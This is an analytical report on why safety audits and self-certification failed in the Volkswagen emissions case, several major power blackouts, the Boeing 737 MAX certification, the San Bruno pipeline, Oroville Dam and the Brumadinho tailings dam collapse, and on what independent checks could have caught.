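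The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW. They reported in 2014 that the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when the engineers tested them in the California air regulator's laboratory.

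The engineers could show the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. California's regulator continued testing, and regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had equipped about 11 million cars worldwide with software to defeat the test.

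A committee of the European Parliament investigated how Europe's approval system had missed the excess emissions of diesel cars. In its 2017 report, the committee found that manufacturers directly paid the technical services that tested their cars, and that the tests often took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories. A manufacturer could also choose which country's authority would approve a car, and some technical services sold advice on getting approval. The committee considered these arrangements a conflict of interest. It also criticized the European Commission and national governments for failing to act on years of evidence that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

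The payments are a good reason to distrust the technical services, but they can't fully explain why the software went undetected. The cars also passed in the laboratory of California's regulator, which had no financial interest in Volkswagen's success. The West Virginia engineers were financially independent of Volkswagen too, but they found the excess emissions because they used a test that the software didn't recognize.

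Since September 2017, the European Union has required road tests for newly approved types of car. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. The first road limit was 168 milligrams, 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and in 2020 it fell to about 114 milligrams, or 1.43 times, for new types. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

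In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that 15 modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit in road tests. The TRUE Initiative, which the council helps run, later took roadside measurements and found that diesels approved under the road-test rules emitted much less than earlier models.

The measurements can't separate the effect of the new test from those of possible fines, fear of another scandal and better exhaust treatment. Manufacturers still pay for approval tests, so a change in who paid can't explain the improvement. The road test has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car may pollute more outside them. But a university or city can now fit its own instruments to a car and compare the results with a legal on-road limit, without using the manufacturer's laboratory.

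## What inquiries into power failures found

After a major blackout, investigators can obtain evidence that auditors rarely see, such as control room recordings and a manufacturer's private simulations. They can often establish which requirement a company missed and who had vouched that the company met it. It is much harder to show that a different system of checking would have prevented the failure.

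### What one failure can show

An inquiry into a single blackout can't establish whether independent audits would have made a failure less likely, because it has no similar group of audited power stations for comparison. Investigators may find that the failed station had certified its own compliance, but if every station in the country does so, the same is true of all the stations that didn't fail.

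Investigators also know how events turned out, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. An unusual reading stands out once the equipment has caught fire. To judge how worrying it should have looked at the time, investigators would have to count the similar readings that were not followed by a fire.

Computer models can partly make up for the missing comparison. The panel that investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal simulated the same day under different conditions. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research center UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that extra inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronized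 with the rest of Europe. These models test changes to the grid, so they can't show whether an auditor would have noticed a wrong setting or whether the owner would have corrected it.

The evidence may also have gaps. For its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the British energy regulator Ofgem tried to find out which small generators had disconnected and when. It could not say with confidence, because most of the local network companies recorded generation only every half hour.

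### The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada

About 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power on August 14, 2003. The failures began in northern Ohio, where three of the utility FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees within 40 minutes. None of the lines was carrying more than its rated load.

The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed earlier that afternoon, and the operators didn't know. The company's computer staff restarted the servers but didn't confirm with the operators that the alarms were working again. The operators therefore did little as power shifted from the lost lines onto others, which then overloaded.

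The U.S.-Canada task force on the 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's operating rules. One required a company that had lost an important line to return its system to a secure condition within 30 minutes, and another required it to warn its neighbors of an emergency. But the rules were voluntary, so nobody could fine the company for breaking them. FirstEnergy also decided for itself how often to inspect and trim the trees near its power lines.

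The task force also found that outside review had failed. The regional reliability council, an association of utilities that included FirstEnergy, had never independently analyzed the voltage limits FirstEnergy considered safe. The task force counted this omission among the causes of the blackout because it had allowed an inadequate practice to continue.

The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The task force also called for enforceable rules on the distance between trees and lines, and for funding that would make NERC and the regional councils independent of the companies they oversaw. Congress made the standards mandatory two years later. NERC had already begun "readiness audits", in which teams that included engineers from other utilities visited control centers.

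When the task force compared the 2003 blackout with earlier ones, it found many of the same problems, including trees touching lines and poorly trained operators. A tree contact had also contributed to a huge blackout in the western states in August 1996. Investigators had told the industry to fix these problems, and some companies hadn't done so. This history was better evidence for mandatory standards than the 2003 blackout alone. Every American utility worked under voluntary standards in 2003, so that blackout couldn't show that mandatory ones worked better.

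### Texas in February 2021

ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, had to order rolling blackouts in February 2011 when cold weather disabled power plants. Afterward, FERC and NERC staff advised plant owners to insulate and heat exposed equipment and to test it before each winter, but the advice was voluntary. They noted that Texas officials had given similar voluntary advice after a freeze in 1989, and that many owners hadn't followed it.

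In February 2021, a longer and colder storm hit the state. ERCOT cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand over nearly three days, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Across Texas and the south-central states, 1,045 generating units failed, ran at reduced output or couldn't start. In their report that November, staff from FERC, NERC and the regional entities identified freezing equipment as the most common cause, followed by fuel problems, mostly with natural gas.

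Before the storm, plant owners had to file emergency plans and send ERCOT an annual declaration that they had completed their winter preparations. ERCOT's staff checked a sample of plants but could only give advice. Texas did not require plants to keep running at any particular temperature, so an executive could truthfully declare that the company had followed its plan even if the plan was too weak for a severe freeze.

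Owners had also stated the lowest temperature that each generating unit could withstand, yet 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened above that temperature. The owners may have been honest, since a design temperature may not account for wind or freezing rain, and insulation wears out. But anyone who planned using their figures would have expected more electricity than the plants could deliver.

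Texas passed a law in June 2021 that required power plants to prepare for extreme weather and raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day. The state kept self-certification. Each company's most senior official had to swear before a notary that its plants were ready, and ERCOT's inspectors then visited plants to check. If a plant has repeated or major failures because of the weather, its owner must hire an outside engineer to assess it.

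In the first winter, 321 of the 324 sites that ERCOT inspected passed. This may be because companies did the work expecting an inspector, or because the inspections were easy to pass. The next storms were a better test. ERCOT got through severe cold in December 2022, January 2024, February 2025 and January 2026 without ordering rolling blackouts, but utilities in the Southeast had to cut customers off during the 2022 storm. Federal investigators again found that most of the units that froze in that storm did so at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand.

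This comparison favors the Texas reforms, but no later storm strained the Texas grid as much for as long as the 2021 storm did. Companies had also added a lot of solar and battery capacity, and the state had begun to require winter preparations at important gas facilities. Nobody has separated the effect of the inspections from the effects of these changes.

### Great Britain on August 9, 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. Such strikes are routine, and the line was back in service within 20 seconds. But the Hornsea 1 wind farm in the North Sea cut its output from 799 megawatts to 62, and the steam turbine at the gas-fired Little Barford power station shut down within a second. Many small generators disconnected too.

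National Grid's Electricity System Operator (ESO), which ran the grid at the time, had enough backup to cover a loss of 1,000 megawatts, but the grid lost at least 2,000. Automatic equipment then cut off more than a million customers to protect the rest. Power returned within 45 minutes, although trains were stranded for longer and one oil refinery took weeks to resume full operations.

Under Britain's Grid Code, large generators must stay connected through a fault like this one and recover to at least 90% of their output within half a second. Ofgem found that the ESO had relied significantly on Hornsea 1's self-certification that it met the code. Little Barford's owner, RWE, had refurbished the station in 2011 and 2012 and confirmed that it still complied. The ESO accepted this without an independent test. Ofgem didn't find that the ESO had broken the code by relying on the companies' assurances,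 but suggested that the code might need strengthening.

The government also commissioned a review, the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), which describes the checks on Hornsea 1 more favorably. Two of the wind farm's three units had passed their compliance tests, and the ESO had limited the third's output until that unit completed more tests. The ESO based these limits on the tests and studies submitted to it. The two accounts are compatible if Hornsea 1 supplied the results and the ESO accepted them.

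Ørsted, which operated Hornsea 1, had run simulations with the manufacturer that suggested the voltage controls would perform poorly once the wind farm reached its full capacity of 1,200 megawatts. Nobody had expected the problem to appear at 799 megawatts. Ørsted hadn't discussed the expected problem with the ESO. The manufacturer had already prepared a software update, which Ørsted had planned to install the following week but installed the day after the blackout.

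An outside engineer who saw the simulations might have insisted on the update before the wind farm exported so much power, or might have agreed with Ørsted that the problem could wait. Ofgem found that the ESO didn't fully understand the wind farm's control system, so an auditor without the right expertise might not have known what to ask for.

The case for an outside test is weaker at Little Barford. The steam turbine shut down in 2019 because its speed sensors disagreed, and investigators never found out why, so a test in 2012 could easily have missed the fault.

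Ofgem found that the ESO was relying on other unchecked promises. Companies that had to supply extra power within 10 seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, and the ESO couldn't show that it had a robust way of checking them. More than 200 megawatts of small generation disconnected when the frequency fell to 49 hertz, although the rules had allowed larger units in this group to use a setting of 47 hertz since 2010. Some devices may also have had internal settings that their manufacturers had chosen and their owners didn't know about, which even an honest owner couldn't certify reliably.

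RWE and Hornsea 1 each agreed to pay £4.5 million to a fund that supports energy consumers. Ofgem accepted these voluntary payments without making a formal legal finding on whether anyone had broken the rules.

Ofgem told the ESO to be more proactive in testing new and modified generators. The government's review also called for better testing and modeling, especially of complex plants, and questioned whether anyone was monitoring small generators properly. The committee that wrote it is a partnership of government, the regulator and industry, including generators and the ESO. For Little Barford, the review relied on the word of the plant's owner, RWE, that repairs were complete, and recorded RWE's confidence that the failure wouldn't happen again.

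### Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025

The collapse of the Iberian grid cut off more than 50 million people, some for 16 hours. In its final report in March 2026, ENTSO-E's panel tested Red Eléctrica's assumption that every generator met its voltage obligations.

Conventional generators in Spain had to keep their reactive output in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that several large generators did not, although it notes that some may have been exempt. Power Magazine adds that some generators seemed to use the manufacturer's default settings instead of the full range that the grid code required.

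The rule itself was weak because a generator could miss its reference value a quarter of the time and still comply, and Spain hadn't specified how quickly a generator should respond when the voltage changed. An auditor could have confirmed that a plant met the 75% rule without learning whether it would respond at 12:32 on the day of the power failure.

The rules for solar and wind plants were even less helpful. Plants following them absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. When about 500 megawatts of large renewable plants reduced their output shortly before the collapse, they also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the already rising voltage higher.

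Spain also left very little margin between its operating limit and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its 400-kilovolt network could at times run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with a normal European limit of 420. But generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so even a plant with correct settings could disconnect almost as soon as the voltage passed the operating limit. The panel also found plants set to disconnect below the required threshold. Some disconnected without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

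Red Eléctrica and the generators drew opposite conclusions about the blackout. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, accused conventional plants of failing to absorb the required reactive power. It also said the plants whose disconnection triggered the blackout had switched off at voltages where the rules didn't allow it.

AELEC, an association of large electricity companies, replied that its members' plants had met their obligations and that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants capable of controlling voltage. A year later, AELEC gave evidence to a commission of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament. At another Congreso hearing, a speaker said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned Red Eléctrica about abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened.

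The panel's findings support part of each account. Generators had not met their requirements, as Red Eléctrica said. But Red Eléctrica switched its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

A document on the website of EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says Spain had earlier experienced persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections of generators and customers, and describes these as symptoms of a systemic problem. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, similarly interprets the panel's report as attributing the generators' poor performance partly to outdated rules.

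By the blackout's first anniversary, there was a dispute over who was at fault. Red Eléctrica claimed in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) that the official reports showed it hadn't failed. But ENTSO-E's panel had expressly declined to assign liability, so its report could not clear Red Eléctrica or hold a generator liable.

Ten days before Red Eléctrica made that claim, Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, had begun proceedings against it. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the CNMC also opened 19 cases concerning power plants. *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*, by Cándido, reports 66 cases by mid-May. The CNMC (2026) said it had found signs of prolonged violations, some on days other than April 28. It also cautioned that the cases didn't in themselves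 attribute the blackout to the companies. A fine could therefore establish that a plant broke the rules without showing that the violation contributed to the blackout.

Penalties have been slow. In October 2026, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases the following March and leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The first proposed fines came in December, more than 19 months after the blackout. They were for minor violations, which carry fines of up to €600,000, according to *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026). *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (El Español, 2026) reported that the regulator might downgrade some serious cases to minor ones. Only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's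 parent company.

The regulator, the CNMC, also has a stake in the dispute. Spain's voltage rule dated from 2000, and Red Eléctrica blamed the CNMC for failing to update it in time. Red Eléctrica's president accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest. The head of the CNMC denied any delay and said the existing tools for controlling voltage had been sufficient. The CNMC approved a new version of the rule soon after the blackout.

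Several proposed reforms would replace assumptions with checks. The panel asked grid operators to verify generators' protection settings and to investigate whenever a plant disconnects unexpectedly, even if nothing else goes wrong. The CNMC (2026) recommended more periodic inspections of protection systems and checks that plants still work properly after their initial certification. Power Magazine reports that the panel also urged regulators to monitor whether their rules work and to back them with incentives and penalties. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to follow up on them.

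The plants meant to restart the grid hadn't had a full test either. Attempts to restore power from local plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for electricity from their neighbors. The CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The panel wants realistic tests at least every three years.

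### The 2025 fire that closed Heathrow

Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London. Heathrow lost one of its three power supplies and closed for most of the next day, disrupting the journeys of more than 200,000 passengers.

Britain's National Energy System Operator, a public body that had taken over the ESO's work, investigated the fire and concluded that moisture had most likely entered a transformer bushing and caused an electrical fault. A bushing is an insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage conductor into the transformer.

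National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owned the transformer, had evidence of this problem almost seven years earlier. An oil sample from July 2018 contained a high level of moisture. Under the company's own guidance, such a reading meant that a fault was imminent and the company should replace the bushing. It didn't, and it later postponed routine maintenance on the transformer.

Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most inquiries, because the company had decided in advance what such a reading meant. Its staff sampled the oil, the laboratory found moisture, and someone recorded the result. An auditor who asked only whether the company tested its oil would have found a satisfactory record, but one who followed up the worst readings could have found that nobody had replaced the bushing.

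The investigators recommended better systems to ensure that companies act on serious defects. They found that Heathrow could have kept running on its two remaining supplies, but that reconfiguring its internal network to use them would take 10 to 12 hours. There was no general standard for how well critical sites such as airports should withstand losing a power supply. Ofgem opened a formal investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission when the report came out.

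### Which of these failures an audit could address

These inquiries found several different problems, and an independent audit would help with only some of them. The four main possibilities are:

- *False declaration:* a company states that it complies when it knows that it doesn't.
- *Unverified assumption:* someone relies on a statement about equipment that nobody has tested. The company may believe the statement too.
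- *Weak rule:* the rule allows something dangerous, so a company can comply and still cause a failure.
- *Ignored finding:* someone has already identified the problem, but nobody fixes it.

None of the five inquiries established that a company had knowingly made a false declaration. This doesn't mean that every company was honest, because the investigators were mainly looking for technical causes. All five inquiries found at least one of the other problems, as the table shows.

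| Event | Unverified assumption | Weak rule | Ignored finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | FirstEnergy's voltage limits were safe | Standards were voluntary | Trees had contributed to earlier blackouts |
| Texas, 2021 | Plants could withstand their stated temperatures | Plants had no minimum temperature to meet | Investigators had advised winter preparations in 2011 |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Hornsea 1 and Little Barford would stay connected | The ESO could accept a generator's word | None clearly established |
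| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators would control voltage as required | Solar and wind plants didn't have to respond to voltage | Overvoltage had disconnected plants before |
| Heathrow, 2025 | None central to the fire | Critical sites had no general resilience standard | An oil sample had shown high moisture |

Independent auditors are most useful against false declarations and unverified assumptions, which call for different kinds of audit. Catching a lie takes independence and access to records that the company can't easily alter. Someone usually has to test the equipment or examine its settings to find an honest mistake, so an independent auditor who had only read Hornsea 1's certificate would have learned little more than the ESO did.

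Even an excellent audit may not prevent a failure if the rule it checks against is weak. A Spanish solar plant that kept its reactive power at the fixed proportion was following the rules, so it should have passed an audit. An auditor could still report that the rule looked dangerous, but only a regulator could change it.

Another audit may also do little about an ignored finding. National Grid Electricity Transmission already had the reading it needed, and it might have filed a second one without acting on it too. The missing safeguards were a deadline for replacing the bushing and someone with the authority to switch off the transformer if the company missed it.

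## What inquiries into aircraft, pipelines and dams found

A safety check can fail for five reasons. The checker may lack independence because they gain something by approving the work. They may lack access to the evidence, or the competence to understand it. Their instructions may limit the scope of the check to the wrong question. Or they may find a dangerous fault but lack the power to make anyone fix it. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

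Disasters or near-disasters followed both self-assessment and outside review. Regulators had relied heavily on the companies' own assessments of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California. Outside engineers had reviewed Oroville Dam in California and a mining dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, and found them acceptable.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every new American airliner, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. For decades, the FAA chose engineers at each company to act on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. In 2009, Boeing began to choose these engineers itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

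The rationale for delegation, as Downer described it, is that the people who design an aircraft understand it best. The FAA delegated more as Boeing developed the MAX. A manufacturer writes a certification plan for each part of the work, explaining how it will show that the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA first left 28 of the 87 plans to Boeing's delegated staff, and by November 2016 it had left them 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

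The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed the following March, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

### How Boeing rated the risk

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, so they tend to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

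Manufacturers rate each possible malfunction by the harm it could do. A "major" failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme maneuver. Because neither rating was catastrophic, Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft has two.

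These ratings assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to unwanted movement by MCAS, but not while they were also dealing with the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

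Boeing also made MCAS much stronger during development. An early version worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Reuters reported that an international panel later found that MCAS had never been evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents sent to the FAA. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version but that key certification engineers did not.

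In 2016, the FAA's specialists in pilot training agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they mistakenly believed it operated only in rare high-speed maneuvers. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived these specialists. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

### What the two MAX investigations found

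The FAA chartered the international panel, which included FAA staff and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), was still very critical of the agency. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel concluded the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design.

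AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged.

The House committee put more weight on conflicts of interest. In 2015, a Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single failed sensor could make MCAS misbehave. Boeing kept the design, and the committee found that the company hadn't told the FAA about the concern. In an internal survey the following year, 39% of responding employees with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX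 Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

Better access to information would probably have helped at least as much as more independence in the certification of the MAX. An engineer with no stake in the aircraft would have had less reason to accept a lenient hazard rating. But an outsider who received the same documents would still have had to notice that they no longer described the software on the aircraft, and the FAA's certification engineers, who didn't work for Boeing, missed this.

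### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each employee Boeing appoints to act on the FAA's behalf, and it assigns advisers whom these employees can consult directly. Managers who interfere with the employees' work can face fines. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about a new design. The FAA has to review their assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates a decision on a new critical feature.

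Boeing still pays these employees. The law also required an expert panel to examine how companies such as Boeing use their delegated authority. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's reorganization had made interference less likely but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an emergency exit the airline didn't need. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug at the factory to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. They hadn't recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

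This failure was in manufacturing, while the 2020 law dealt mainly with design. In 2025, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also faulted the FAA, whose audits and enforcement hadn't made Boeing fix a known, recurring problem with recording the removal of parts. The FAA didn't depend on Boeing for its income, so its failure was mostly one of scope and power.

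The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. In 2019, it had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This allows the FAA to compare the defects that each side finds in similar aircraft.

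### San Bruno: audits of a plan with wrong data

The explosion in San Bruno involved much simpler technology. On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured beneath a residential neighborhood near San Francisco. The rupture left a crater about 72 feet long, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took almost 95 minutes to shut off the gas.

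The pipe had a lengthwise seam that was welded only from the outside in 1956. Officials said a visual inspection could easily have revealed the defect, the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reported. But PG&E's records listed the pipe as seamless.

This error undermined PG&E's safety plan. Since 2004, federal rules have required each company to write its own plan for identifying the threats to each gas transmission pipeline in a populated area, ranking them and inspecting for them. PG&E believed its pipe was seamless and so couldn't have a bad seam. On that assumption, it was reasonable to look for corrosion on the outside of the pipe instead, but the method PG&E used couldn't detect a faulty weld.

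The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, audited the plan in 2005 and again in 2010, a few months before the explosion. The NTSB found that these audits had missed almost all of the plan's problems, and it listed the commission's failure to detect them among the causes of the accident. The NTSB also thought that errors in the pipe data should have been apparent. PG&E's records listed the pipe as seamless, but no qualified American manufacturer made seamless pipe of that diameter when PG&E installed the line, so an auditor who knew the industry could have questioned the entry from the records alone.

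In a filing to the commission, the City and County of San Francisco (2011) argued that the commission had to manage audits of PG&E's safety systems itself, to keep them independent of the company. Emails that became public in 2014 showed that the commission had its own problem with independence, because PG&E executives had privately lobbied its officials over which judge would hear a rate case. But the emails don't show that anyone softened a pipeline audit, and the commission's own staff had carried out the audits that missed the error.

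Regulators had also waived a check that didn't depend on PG&E's records. In a pressure test, the operator fills a pipe with water at a higher pressure than the gas will reach and sees whether it holds. California exempted existing pipelines in 1961, and the federal government did the same in 1970. The NTSB concluded that a test would probably have exposed the defect. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, said that government "cannot trust alone, it must verify through effective oversight", according to PublicCEO.

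After the explosion, the NTSB urged PG&E to find reliable records supporting the pressure in its pipelines or to test the pipelines with water. In 2016, a federal jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the NTSB's investigation. A 2019 federal rule requires companies to verify the safe pressure of many older, untested pipelines by 2035.

### Oroville: nine reviews of one spillway

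Unlike the pipeline in San Bruno, Oroville Dam had regular reviews by outside engineers. The California Department of Water Resources owns the dam, which is the tallest in the United States. On February 7, 2017, water got under the concrete floor of the main spillway, the channel that releases water when the reservoir is high. The water lifted part of the floor and washed away the ground underneath. The operators reduced the flow, and the reservoir rose until it spilled over the emergency spillway for the first time, onto a natural hillside.

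The dam held, but after only 1.6 feet of water had gone over the top, the hillside eroded so fast that officials ordered nearly 188,000 people to leave.

FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) explains that federal rules dating from 1965 require the owners of many hydroelectric dams to have an independent consultant inspect the dams every five years. Consultants completed the ninth such review at Oroville Dam in 2014. State and federal inspectors also visited regularly.

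FERC required an independent inquiry, and two professional associations recommended its members to the owner. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that much of the evidence had been available for half a century. Builders had laid parts of the spillway on weak, weathered rock and clay, although the plans called for sound rock. The concrete should have been at least 15 inches thick, but drainpipes jutted into it and left 7 inches or less above them. It cracked along the drains soon after construction. In 1969, observers described the large flows from the drains as "mystifying". Later inspectors came to see both the cracks and the flows as normal.

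The forensic team's main explanation was that the five-year reviews focused on changes since the previous review. The faults had been there from the beginning, so they did not count as changes. The team found descriptions that reviewers had copied from one report to the next. It found no record that anyone had examined the design, construction and performance of the spillway floor together in detail. Reviews that repeat each other are likely to miss the same faults, so nine of them may catch little more than one.

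Reviewers also misunderstood the geology. Early reports described the weathered rock accurately. But in 2005, after outside groups questioned the emergency spillway's safety, the owner said in a memo that the bedrock wouldn't erode. The attached records suggested otherwise, and FERC apparently didn't notice. A 2009 study assumed that the hillside had only 3 to 4 feet of erodible material, though its own table showed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.

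In 2014, experts met to list the ways the dam could fail, and they came close to identifying what happened three years later. They set that possibility aside because they thought the rock was sound and that losing the spillway floor wouldn't empty the reservoir. They may have been right about the reservoir, but their definition of failure left out an event that forced a mass evacuation and led to repairs costing the state more than $1 billion.

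The forensic team thought it likely that no true spillway expert had played a significant part in the structure's design, inspection or repair. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report calls California's dam crisis a wake-up call* notes that the principal designer had just finished graduate school and had never designed a spillway. Inspectors often looked at the spillway from a deck at the top, where they could see only its upper, flatter part. The team doubted that closer inspection would have helped much, because inspectors didn't consider the cracks serious.

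At FERC's request, a separate panel examined the agency's role. Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*, agreed that parts of the consultants' reviews were updates rather than independent checks. They also noted that FERC had advised the owner in 1995 to map the cracks and repairs, but that neither side followed up adequately. The owner classed the repairs as routine maintenance, so it didn't have to submit them for review.

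The owner chose and paid the consultants, but neither inquiry found that fees had influenced them. The forensic team thought that the owner's opinions had strongly influenced the 2014 experts' view of the rock, which is a subtler form of dependence. The owner, in turn, had become more confident in the dam because so many independent consultants had approved it. The outside reviews may therefore have made the owner less likely to do its own checks.

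### How FERC changed the reviews

In December 2021, FERC adopted rules that replace the uniform five-year review with two alternating kinds. Every ten years, a team must make a comprehensive assessment that covers the original drawings, past analyses, and possible failures and their risks. A narrower inspection takes place midway between these assessments.

FERC now approves the whole team instead of a single consultant, and the dam's owner has to show that the team has the right skills for that dam. Nobody may review their own earlier work. Reports can't incorporate earlier ones by reference, and a team that agrees with an old analysis has to explain why. FERC can also reject a consultant whose earlier reports it has turned down.

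These changes mostly address competence and scope. Owners still hire the consultants, and the inspection between comprehensive assessments covers less than the old five-year review did. Hendron and colleagues had also proposed that a permanent board of experts examine the reviews of five to ten high-hazard dams each year. This would test whether consultants were forming their own opinions, which is hard to judge from a finished report.

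According to the California Department of Water Resources (2021), Congress added a further safeguard for Oroville by directing FERC to have the department ask a professional association, the United States Society on Dams, to nominate consultants for a new risk analysis.

### Brumadinho: a certificate under dispute

The evidence of commercial pressure is much stronger at Brumadinho. The dam there held tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. It collapsed on January 25, 2019, and the flood killed 270 people, many of them workers at the mine. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. In June and September 2018, TÜV SÜD's engineers had signed declarations that the dam was stable.

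A dam's factor of safety is its estimated strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for a sudden loss of drainage in the tailings. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but Brazilian rules didn't then set a clear minimum for this calculation, and TÜV SÜD's engineers accepted a lower threshold.

In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer emailed colleagues that the dam would probably miss the required margin. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign the declaration, and that without it, work at the mine would stop. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police he had felt pressure from a Vale manager and feared losing the contract. Prosecutors say Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm balked at certifying the dam.

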